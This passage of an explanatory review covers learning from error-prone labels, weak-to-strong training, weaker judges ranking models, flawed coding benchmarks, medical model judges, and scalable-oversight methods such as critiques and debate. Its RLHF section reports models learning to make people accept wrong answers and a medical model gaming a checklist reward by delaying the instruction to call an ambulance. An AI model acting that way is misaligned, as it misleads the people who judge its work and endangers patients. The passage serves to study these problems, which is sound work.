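Checking the statement is often easier in mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a project to test its model Claude on converting the proof into a form that a computer can check. A mathematician can confirm that such a conversion proves the right theorem by reading only the formal version of that line and the definitions it uses.

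Nobody has a precise definition of a tumour or a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so a developer can't write the specification that a proof of correct detection would need. An engineer may be able to prove that a car's software commands the brakes whenever its detector reports a pedestrian within 20 metres. But the engineer still has to test the detector against labels or measurements to find out whether it reports the pedestrians who are there.

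## Learning from fallible labels and surpassing them

A model that learns from experts' labels can become more accurate than the experts. This depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random errors average out

Suppose radiologists label 10,000 chest X-rays for cancer and get 20% of them wrong at random. Training finds a rule that fits as many of the labels as possible. Among 25 X-rays that show the same kind of tumour, about 20 are labelled "cancer" and about five "healthy". If nothing in the images distinguishes those five from the rest, the best-fitting rule labels all 25 "cancer", which is correct.

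The arithmetic is the same as for a majority vote, but the votes come from similar cases instead of several readers of one case. The majority label is wrong in 5.8% of groups of five similar X-rays, but in only about 0.04% of groups of 25. A large network can also memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones, so training has to stop before that happens.

The same errors would not average out in a test set, where each label counts separately.

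### Consistent errors don't

Now suppose 200 of the 10,000 X-rays show a faint tumour behind the heart, and the radiologists label all 200 "healthy". They still make random errors on 20% of the others.

| X-ray shows | Number | Labelled "cancer" | Model's answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in the open lung | 1,000 | 800 | cancer |
| Faint tumour behind the heart | 200 | 0 | healthy |
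| No tumour | 8,800 | 1,760 | healthy |

The radiologists' labels are right on 78.4% of the X-rays. The model trained on them is right on 98%, but it misses every tumour behind the heart. More labels from the same radiologists wouldn't fix this, and a test set they labelled would hide these misses.

A model trained on yes-or-no labels overcomes its labellers' errors if most labels are right for every kind of case it can tell apart, and if it gets enough examples of each kind. A small change in the labellers' error rate can determine whether it succeeds. If the radiologists missed 40% of the tumours behind the heart, the model would learn to find all of them, but if they missed 60%, it would find none and do worse than the radiologists, who would still find 40%.

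The condition also depends on the model. If its images were too coarse to show where a shadow lies, it would treat all 1,200 tumours as one kind of case. Two thirds of them are labelled "cancer", so it would call them all cancer, including the 200 that the radiologists always miss. With sharper images, it could learn to miss those 200 too.

Li and Cai (2026) prove a general version of this for simple linear models in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. The model being trained, called the student, inherits only the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Picking the most accurate labeller is therefore not always the best way to train a model.

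### Classifiers trained on corrupted labels

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Who Said What* how well a small network tolerates random errors in its training labels. They trained the network to read handwritten digits. With correct labels, it misread 1.01% of the test images. When they changed half of the training labels to a random wrong digit, it misread 2.29%, and when they changed 80%, it misread 8.23%.

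The network could learn from mostly wrong labels because the errors were spread across the nine other digits. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the right digit gets 20% of the labels and each wrong digit gets only about 9%. With more than two possible answers, the right label has to be the most common one but doesn't need a majority.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images of digits, with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. For each digit, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, and each wrong digit accounted for about 10. Their best network still identified 91% of the test images correctly. Skewing the errors towards particular wrong digits made little difference until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

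Learning from such poor labels takes much more data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000.

In both studies, the chance of a wrong label didn't depend on what the individual image looked like, so an untidy 4 was no more likely to be mislabelled than a neat one. But experts make more mistakes on faint tumours than on obvious ones. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a network can outdo its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random".

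### Modelling each labeller separately

When several experts label a training set, developers usually merge their answers into one label per case. Guan and colleagues instead trained a network to predict how each of 31 doctors would grade a photograph of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. Each doctor had graded only some of the photographs. The network had a separate output for each doctor, but the rest of the network was shared, so it could predict a doctor's grades for photographs the doctor had never seen. They then learned how much weight to give each doctor's predicted grades.

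The results were scored against the consensus of three retina specialists. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion chose the wrong one of five grades for 23.8% of the photographs. The weighted version did better than both this network and more complicated versions that changed the weights from one photograph to the next.

This method can reduce the influence of careless doctors, but it can't do much about a mistake that most of them make. The weights depend on how well the simulated doctors predict the grades given by the doctors who saw a photograph. A doctor who is alone in correctly noticing a certain kind of lesion would therefore tend to get a lower weight.

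Keeping each labeller's labels separate can also make a model's confidence more realistic. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) compared two ways of combining models that find objects in microscope images. One trained a separate model on each labeller's labels, and the other trained the models on mixed labels. Separate training gave confidence levels closer to how often the models were right, with no loss of accuracy. The study had only two labellers and a small dataset.

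### Eleven consultants and eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from a single expert. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record gave six facts, such as heart rate, blood pressure and adrenaline dose. They trained one model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another hospital's intensive-care database. Within an hour of these records, half of the patients had left intensive care alive and the other half had died.

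The models often disagreed about the new patients. The average kappa between two models was 0.26, with a range of −0.01 to 0.48 across pairs. Agreement was lower for patients about to leave (Fleiss' kappa 0.17) than for those about to die (0.27).

Some of this disagreement came from the consultants' grading habits. One consultant had given an E to 10% of the training cases and another to only 1.7%. Their models gave an E to 11.2% and 1.5% of the new patients, respectively. Each model had reproduced its consultant's grades well, so a developer who checked it against them would have found nothing wrong.

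Merging the grades didn't solve the problem. Sylolypavan and colleagues counted an A as correct for patients who left alive and an E as correct for those who died. By this measure, a model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants was right for 25% of patients. A model trained on the votes of only the "learnable" consultants, those whose grades a model could reproduce most accurately, was right for 44%. The researchers recommend checking learnability before seeking a consensus.

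That advice needs care because learnability measures consistency, and a consultant who always makes the same mistake is easy to learn from. The 44% is also poor, since a program that gave every patient an A would have been right for 50%. The models did better, and agreed more, when they had five hours of readings per patient instead of one. With only 60 training cases and few E grades, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from different standards and how much from slips that a larger training set would have averaged out.

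### Weak-to-strong training

Developers may one day have to train models that are better than any human at a task, using labels from people who can't fully judge the results. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using labels from a small model instead of people. Training a more capable model on labels from a less capable source is called *weak-to-strong training*.

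They first trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples, with mistakes. Then they trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with true labels − supervisor's score)

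In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, correctly classified 56.6% of photographs. A newer vision model classified 64.2% correctly when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. With AlexNet's labels, the newer model therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels, or 41.5%. A model only as accurate as the one that labelled its training data would score 0% on this measure, and a less accurate one would score below 0%.

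The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels on in steps |
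| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points more after extra training on the conversations |

The addition that worked so well on language tasks was a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for keeping its own confident answer even when the label contradicts it. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels can be enough because a large model has already learned much about such tasks from its general training, so the labels only have to show which task to do.

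Their experiments also tested whether the pattern of errors matters when the number of errors stays the same. The student became much more accurate than its labels when they flipped labels at random, but it barely improved on a supervisor built so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly. In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, and the share of the gap that the student recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss.

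In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the small model's errors, perhaps because those errors are hard for another model to imitate. Human supervisors' errors may be easier to imitate, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore be too optimistic about human supervision.

### Unfamiliar data and harmful labels

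In the 2023 experiments, all the examples for a task came from the same source. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested what happens when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. They trained the supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label 19 kinds of corrupted photographs. For 11 of the 19, the student performed worse than its supervisor.

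The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on the cases where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. On three image collections with natural shifts, such as tissue slides from a different hospital, ordinary training recovered 1.8% of the gap on average, while RAVEN with three supervisors recovered 16.1%. On the tissue slides, RAVEN raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.7%, still far below the 97.9% possible with true labels.

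RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without seeing any true labels for the new data. However, the supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points. Starting training with the cases the supervisors agree on is also risky when they share a mistake, because the student learns that mistake first.

Other researchers try to discard harmful labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained the student to predict whether it already knows the answer to a question. When it probably does, its own answer replaces the weak label. With GPT-2 supervising a much larger model, this raised the share of the gap recovered from 46% to 65% on science questions and from 4% to 15% on yes-or-no reading questions. On the reading questions, the confidence loss from the 2023 study left the student worse than its supervisor, recovering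 −11% of the gap.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a small network to estimate how likely each of the supervisor's answers is to be right, based on the supervisor's internal activity as it answers. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. On general-knowledge questions, students trained this way were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels in five of eight supervisor-student pairings, and better in one.

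On chess puzzles, training on filtered labels sometimes worked better than training on the answer key. The supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. Its largest student solved 38.1% after training on unfiltered labels, 44.1% after training on filtered labels and 39.9% after training on the answer key. The filter had mostly chosen easier puzzles, and about 95% of the labels it kept matched the key. Some of the labels that didn't match were good moves too, and a chess engine often rated them above the key's move. In another family of models, though, the largest student solved only 41.5% of puzzles after training on filtered labels, compared with 54.5% after training on the answer key.

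These results aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. On the general-knowledge questions, for example, one supervisor scored 52.6%, while its largest student scored 79.4% before any training and 87.0% after training on true labels. By the 2023 formula, the student had recovered 78% of the gap before training on any weak labels.

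### Being better and knowing it

All these experiments use true labels to show that the student beat its supervisor. Burns and colleagues note that nobody will have such labels for tasks that people can't evaluate. They also scored their students against true labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half the language tasks until later.

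An overseer without true labels may not know when to stop training, because finding the point of highest accuracy requires those labels. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it picked up the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the peak would have raised the gap recovered on language tasks by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end.

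The newer filtering methods also need true labels, though from a related task. Lang and colleagues trained their predictor on science questions with known answers. Its AUC for predicting which questions the student could answer was 0.89 on another set of science questions, but 0.48 on mathematical word problems, which is no better than guessing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter also worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

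Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data alone can't settle whether a student is better than its supervisor. In their example, each case has three features, u, z and v, and each feature is +1 or −1 at random. The supervisor's answer is 2u + z + v. The student can't use v, so it learns to answer 2u + z. Whether dropping v was an improvement depends on the right answer:

| Right answer | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
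|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student is worse without v in the first row, where v was useful information, and better without it in the second, where v was misleading. An overseer would see the same cases, labels and student answers in both. Without true labels, any method of telling the two situations apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however much unlabelled data it uses.

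A limited number of true labels can settle the question. The number needed depends on how close the comparison is and how much the unlabelled data leave undetermined. A student with a more complex internal representation doesn't necessarily need more labels. The proof covers only linear students, so it gives no exact figure for a large language model. Biopsies could supply the true labels for a model that reads X-rays, but Burns and colleagues expect that people won't be able to tell reliably whether a million lines of complicated code written by a superhuman model are safe to run.

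## Judging a model that is better than its judge

A developer who has no true labels for a task has to rely on a judge, a person or model that scores another system's outputs. Once the system is better than the judge, its scores become hard to interpret. The argument for this has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Claims about a model rest on a judge's verdicts.
2. The judge is wrong on some cases.
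3. The model is wrong on fewer.
4. So when the two disagree, the judge is usually the one who is wrong.
5. So a higher score from this judge need not mean a better model.

### How well the premises hold

Some claims about a model can be tested without a judge. A chess engine's wins show how strong it is, whatever grandmasters think of its moves, and patient outcomes or computer-checked proofs can settle some other questions. But no later event shows whether a summary of a patient's visit was complete, so someone has to read it and decide.

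Experts disagree often enough to show that judges make mistakes. The error rate of a judge's verdicts is what matters here, and it may be lower than the judge's error rate when doing the task alone.

The judge's scores can't show whether the model makes fewer mistakes than the judge. If the two agree on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the model may be flawless and the judge wrong on 20%, or the other way round. A developer who dismisses a poor score by claiming the model is better than its judge needs separate evidence, such as the actual outcomes of some of the cases.

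If a model really is better than its judge at yes-or-no questions, the judge is wrong in most of their disagreements. Suppose the judge is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and the model on 50, and their errors are independent. They agree on the 10 questions that both get wrong. That leaves 190 disagreements in which the judge is wrong and 40 in which the model is, so the judge is wrong in 83% of them. More shared errors would reduce both numbers equally, and the judge's would stay larger. But if the model were wrong on 190 questions instead of 50, the judge would be wrong in only 52% of disagreements.

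### Is checking easier than answering?

One objection is that a judge can often verify an answer that it couldn't have produced. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. A judge might then be much worse than the model at the task and still rarely give a wrong verdict.

How much this helps depends on what the model gives the judge to check. If a model outputs only "cancer", a radiologist can check it only by reading the X-ray, which is the original task. On yes-or-no questions, a judge who sees only the model's answer grades it correctly exactly as often as the judge would have answered the question correctly.

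Longer outputs give a judge more to check, but this mostly helps it find errors in the text rather than omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, in a test of eight designs, model judges were good at detecting added or altered content in clinical notes. But the judges could tell an intact note from one with a fact removed little better than chance, even when instructed to check completeness. Their detection of missing facts partly recovered when they compared every fact in the transcript with the note, but doing that is much of the work of writing the note.

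### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a weaker judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models answer the same 800 correctly, plus some of the other 200. The developer has no answer key, so it uses the judge's answers as one.

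| Questions | Judge | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | right | right | right |
| 50 | wrong | right | right |
| 100 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 50 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| True accuracy | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| Score against the judge | 100% | 95% | 85% |

The weaker model agrees with the judge on the 800 questions that both get right and the 150 that both get wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The stronger model shares only 50 of the judge's mistakes, so it scores ten points lower. A flawless model would score 80%, the lowest possible score for a model that answers correctly whenever the judge does.

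That last condition makes the scores misleading. If the errors were independent, the two models would score 71% and 77%, which is the right order. In general, a model's score rises when it improves on questions the judge gets right and falls when it improves on questions the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research on image classifiers in which the better of two classifiers was mostly right wherever the worse one was. The more closely a set of models follows that pattern, the more of its improvements are on questions the judge gets wrong.

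With more than two possible answers, the effect is weaker because a model and a judge can give different wrong answers. When two language models both get a four-choice question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, the two models in the table would score 89% and 83%, which still puts them in the wrong order.

Dorner and colleagues also tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, as the answer key for grading the top ten models in a public ranking from July 2024. The resulting order was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

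A model judge that agrees with people at a high rate, which developers often cite in its defense, can still rank two close models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right about 97% of each model's answers. A model's score will be three points too high if every mistake is accepting a wrong answer, and three points too low if every mistake is rejecting a right one. The judge could err in opposite directions for two models, so only a gap of more than six points guarantees that they are ranked correctly. Leading models often differ by a point or two. Guaranteeing their order without further assumptions would take a judge that is right more than 99% of the time for every model.

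### At most half the labels

A developer can correct a judge's scores with a small set of true labels. One method is the Rogan-Gladen formula. Another, *prediction-powered inference*, measures the judge's average error on a random sample and subtracts it. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of a model's 100,000 answers. People with access to the truth check a random sample of 500 other answers and accept 90%, while the judge accepts 84% of the same 500. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is six points too low, so the corrected score is 85% plus six points, or 91%.

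The correction gives the right answer on average however bad the judge is. Its precision is another matter, because the estimate of the judge's error still comes from only 500 answers. Dorner and colleagues ask how many true labels such a method can save. For yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample, they prove that no unbiased method can stretch the true labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

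Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict on an answer and whether the answer is right. Collecting more verdicts from the judge doesn't raise this limit. The paper then proves that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The judge can therefore reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of at most 2, so a test that needs 1,000 true labels without a judge needs at least 500 with one.

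For example, if a model gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 and the judge also makes 50 mistakes, the judge can at best reject all 50 wrong answers along with 50 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false, and only true labels can show which half. In less favourable cases, the judge barely reduces the number of true labels needed.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected (of 50) | Right answers rejected (of 950) | True labels needed instead of 1,000 |
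|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the model, no shared errors | 50 | 50 | 526 |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 40 | 190 | 903 |
| 80% accurate, model right wherever the judge is | 0 | 150 | 991 |

The savings in the experiments were modest too. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, the best possible factor stayed below 2 in every case except Llama 2 7B, which is so much weaker than its judges that the theorem doesn't apply to it. On MMLU the factor was often far below 2. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but not enough to raise the factor above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. All these models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

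*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) derives a matching limit on how far a model judge can reduce the number of human reviews a study needs. A study that would need 200 reviews without a judge still needs at least 200 × (1 − ρ²) with one. If ρ² is 0.7, the minimum is 60, and 2,000 verdicts from the judge bring the requirement down to 65. If ρ² is 0.5, the minimum is 100.

One way around the limit is to use a judge that is more accurate than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes can make the labels go up to four times as far, so the objection that checking can be easier than answering matters here. Another way is to give up the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range and accepts a small bias. This lowered the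 average squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

All of these methods still need some true labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers poorly instructed crowdworkers. If people's verdicts are less accurate than the model's answers, treating those verdicts as the truth only replaces one weak judge with another.

### Tests that rejected correct code

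Code seems easy to check, since a computer can run it. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. The tests come from the change that the project's programmers originally made to fix the problem. Three software engineers independently reviewed each candidate problem to remove unfair ones.

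By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

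In 49 of these problems, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. For instance, one set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one. The last seven had other faults.

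The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hardest for models, but 82 flawed problems are still 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If their tests always rejected correct work, a programmer who solved every problem as described would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best models of the time.

A model could beat that ceiling by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Near the top of the scale, then, a model that had seen the answer could pass while one that worked out a different correct answer failed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

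OpenAI's audit looked for errors among the problems o3 often failed, so it provides little information about wrong fixes that pass the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review fixes that had passed, and reported that they would not merge many of them. But its main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests, because engineers had already screened out unfair tests. OpenAI's findings make that assumption doubtful.

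SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, had similar problems. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

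If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes probably explain some of these passes. The engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so the other 445 may also contain faults.

In this audit, models also helped people check a reference standard. OpenAI says such flaws are much easier to find now that models can inspect tests and failed attempts in detail. The engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis, which limited its influence on them. When the agents flagged a type of fault, the engineers agreed 74% of the time.

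### Model judges in medicine

In medicine, a judge that passes bad answers is more dangerous than one that rejects good ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Gershon and colleagues examined a system that advises doctors treating children. The model judges broadly agreed with physicians when rating safety on a scale. But when asked only for a pass or fail, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

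When unsafe answers are rare, a judge can agree with experts on most answers and still miss the unsafe ones, so testing a judge requires many unsafe answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes a check in which three physicians rated answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. The physicians considered too few answers in the first two sets unsafe to allow an estimate of how many the judge would catch, so the study added a third set with more unsafe answers.

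Other studies have found milder leniency. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 61 of 88 conversations about cancer treatment "strong". Two medically trained annotators, after settling their disagreements, gave that rating to 42. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four model judges decided whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. Compared with the clinicians, GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict on 1. Grok, the most balanced of the four models, was too lenient on 10 and too strict on 4. Combining the models' verdicts did not bring them closer to the clinicians'.

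But model judges aren't always lenient. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of model judges tended to give lower scores than clinicians when the two differed. On some questions, including how well an AI agent judged the urgency of a case, the panel was within one point of clinicians' scores more often than clinicians were within one point of each other's. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* covers 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic. Its judge had 94.6% sensitivity and 90.2% specificity against physicians' reviews, and didn't clearly tend to err in one direction.

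Some of the difference between studies may come from how researchers instruct the judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial programs that write clinical notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A judge's verdict is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared the same judge, with the same instructions, with physicians.

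Physicians and trained annotators, the reference in all these studies, also make mistakes. In the cancer study, the two annotators agreed on the accuracy of the evidence in only 60.2% of conversations. Some answers that physicians or annotators called unsafe and a judge passed may have been safe. Such mistakes could explain part of the leniency in the milder cases, but hardly why a judge would pass nearly everything physicians consider unsafe.

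### Training a model to win approval

The judge's error rate, treated as fixed so far, can rise when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, because training favours any answer the judge approves of, including a wrong answer that looks right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. The researchers asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after this training, with three to ten minutes for each. The model's tasks were answering questions about a long text and writing short programs.

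Training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Afterwards, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would have thought the model had improved.

The researchers could detect this because they had an answer key for the reading questions and automatic tests for the programs. Judges with more time might have done better, and the models were much weaker than today's. But the result implies that a developer who uses a judge's error rates from before training to correct scores afterwards, a common shortcut, will overstate how good the model has become.

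Model judges can have the same effect. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of medical consultations in which the training reward added up points for separate items on a checklist. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that had not been used in training.

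They recommend using cases that played no part in development to test any change guided by a judge's scores, with assessors who don't know which version they are rating. These assessors can still miss the same errors as the judge.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

An expert who can't answer a question may still know that one of the proposed answers is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but be sure that the heart isn't the cause of the symptoms. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

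Suppose each patient has one of four diseases, each from a different specialty. For each patient, the developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the patient has the disease in that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the disease, while a "no" rules out one of the three wrong diseases, each of which is equally likely to be ruled out.

Among the patients with a "no", a model that gives a wrong diagnosis therefore has a one in three chance of naming the disease that the specialist ruled out. If that happens for 3.3% of these patients, the model must be wrong about three times as many, or 10%. With K options, the formula is

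accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of answers that a specialist ruled out

A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of a given number of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many "no" answers, where K is the number of options per question and accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. That is about 3.2 times as many for a model that is right on 90% of questions with four options, and 71 times as many for one that is right on 20% of questions with 16 options.

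Yin and colleagues tested the method on exams with known answers. The table shows average estimates of a model's accuracy from 300 labels of each kind, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Exam | Options | Whole answer key | 300 full answers | 300 ruled-out options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) |

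Combining both kinds of label gave steadier estimates than either alone. The ruled-out options also worked as a signal for automatically designing teams of AI agents. On three tests, these teams did better than several designed by hand, although Yin and colleagues reported only the better of two ways of using the signal.

The specialists in these experiments were simulated. A program generated their answers from the answer key, so they were never wrong. Suppose real specialists miss the disease in their own field 10% of the time. With four options, about 3.2% of their "no" answers would then rule out the correct diagnosis. A flawless model would still give that diagnosis, so the formula would put its accuracy at 90.3%. A model that missed the disease in the same patients as the specialists would score 100% on these cases. The method allows for experts who each know only one field, but it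 doesn't correct for mistakes that experts and models share.

The list of options also has to include the right answer. If a patient has a fifth disease that nobody thought of, all four specialists will correctly say "no", and the model can't give a correct diagnosis from the list. Many tasks, such as writing a treatment plan, have no such list. Yin and colleagues suggest breaking some of these tasks into parts. For example, engineers looking for a fault in a large system could each say whether it is in their own component.

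### Critiques and debate

Another approach is to help the judge find mistakes. A second model reads the answer and writes a critique that points to specific faults, which the judge can check. This relies on faults being easier to check than to find, as the factors of a large number are. A programmer might need an hour to find a bug in a long program but only a minute to confirm it once someone has pointed to the line.

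OpenAI researchers tried this on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), and the critiques helped people find flaws they would have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), they trained a model to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The model also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers.

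The model also invented bugs, which could lead a judge to reject a correct answer. People working with the model invented fewer bugs than the model did alone and caught about as many real ones.

These experiments tested critics on bugs that people had inserted or had already found. A bug that no person could find would be in neither group, so the experiments can't measure how well critics detect the errors that matter most when a model is better than its judge. A critic may also share a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the answer. Its critique then won't mention the mistake, and a judge may take the omission as a sign that the answer is correct.

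In a debate, two models defend different answers and attack each other's reasoning, and the judge picks a winner. This is meant to help the judge because a false claim should be harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a long story, but the judges had not. Each debater argued for one of two answers to a question about the story and could quote passages, which a program checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without a debate and 88% of the time after one. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

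The researchers scored the judges against an answer key made by people who had read the stories. The judges lacked the text, and a verified quotation supplied what they were missing. A judge may instead have all the facts but be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks of that kind, such as mathematics, and reported mixed results when comparing debate with letting the judge answer directly.

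The set-up also guaranteed that one debater defended the right answer. If two models both overlook a tumour behind the heart, they may debate which of two harmless explanations fits the X-ray, and the judge can only choose between two wrong answers.

### Checking answers against each other

Evaluators can sometimes catch a model's mistakes without knowing any right answers, because some combinations of answers can't all be right. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 45% chance of not happening must be wrong, because the two numbers add up to 115%. Whatever the true chance is, their combined error is at least 15 percentage points.

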